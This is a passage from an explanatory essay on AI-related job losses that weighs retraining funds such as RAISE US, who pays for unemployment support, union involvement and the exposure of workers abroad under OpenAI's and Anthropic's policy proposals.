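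In June 2026, Microsoft joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon in funding RAISE US, a retraining nonprofit led by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Constantin (2026), in *RAISE US*, calls it a $500 million push in the headline and a $1 billion nonprofit elsewhere. Even $1 billion could retrain only 100,000 people at $10,000 each, and it would come to less than $120 for each of the 8.5 million people in the Tier 2 example.

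### Who bears the cost

The most serious criticism of these plans is that AI companies would keep releasing models while governments paid for the consequences. Taxpayers would largely fund longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance. The companies contribute research money and voluntary gifts, and would pay new taxes only if a legislature passed them. Fortune (2026) reported that critics called OpenAI's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", or avoiding regulation by talking about something grander.

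Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* is more generous. It warns readers to expect self-interest from any technology company but finds OpenAI's paper more comprehensive than anything governments had produced. Both assessments can be right, because a company may have good ideas about welfare and still risk little by publishing them while Congress shows no sign of acting.

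Anthropic again answers that a company acting alone would lose customers to rivals, so it wants rules that hold every company to the same standard. This is a good argument for legislation, but not for delaying the rules on pace until unemployment reaches 10%. The framework cites economists who argue that society should steer or stagger a new technology when it causes large disruption and the means of compensating people are imperfect. By Anthropic's own account, American unemployment insurance is already imperfect.

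Taxing developers alone may also raise too little. In the earlier example, the junior analyst's employer pays $20,000 a year for an AI replacement. At $450 a week, a year of unemployment benefits costs the government $23,400, so even a tax that took all the developer's revenue from that job would fall short. If the analyst used to cost $90,000 a year, the employer saves $70,000, part of which may go to its shareholders or customers. A government that wanted everyone who gained to pay would therefore have to tax profits or capital gains across the economy, including at many companies that have never built an AI model.

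Unions tend to want a say before jobs are lost. In October 2025, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called for collective bargaining over AI and for workers to help shape the technology. Anthropic has said it will consult unions, and its research fund would support experiments comparing AI systems designed with workers to those imposed by managers. OpenAI's proposal for "formal input" goes a little further. Neither amounts to bargaining, because an employer can still consult workers and then replace them.

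Workers outside the United States have even less protection under these plans. A call centre in Manila might close because its American clients switch to Claude, but any tax on Anthropic would go mainly to the US Treasury. Only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection, according to figures in Anthropic's framework. The company says its principles are global and its research fund is open to projects abroad, but its three tiers depend on American unemployment, which job losses in the Philippines would not raise.
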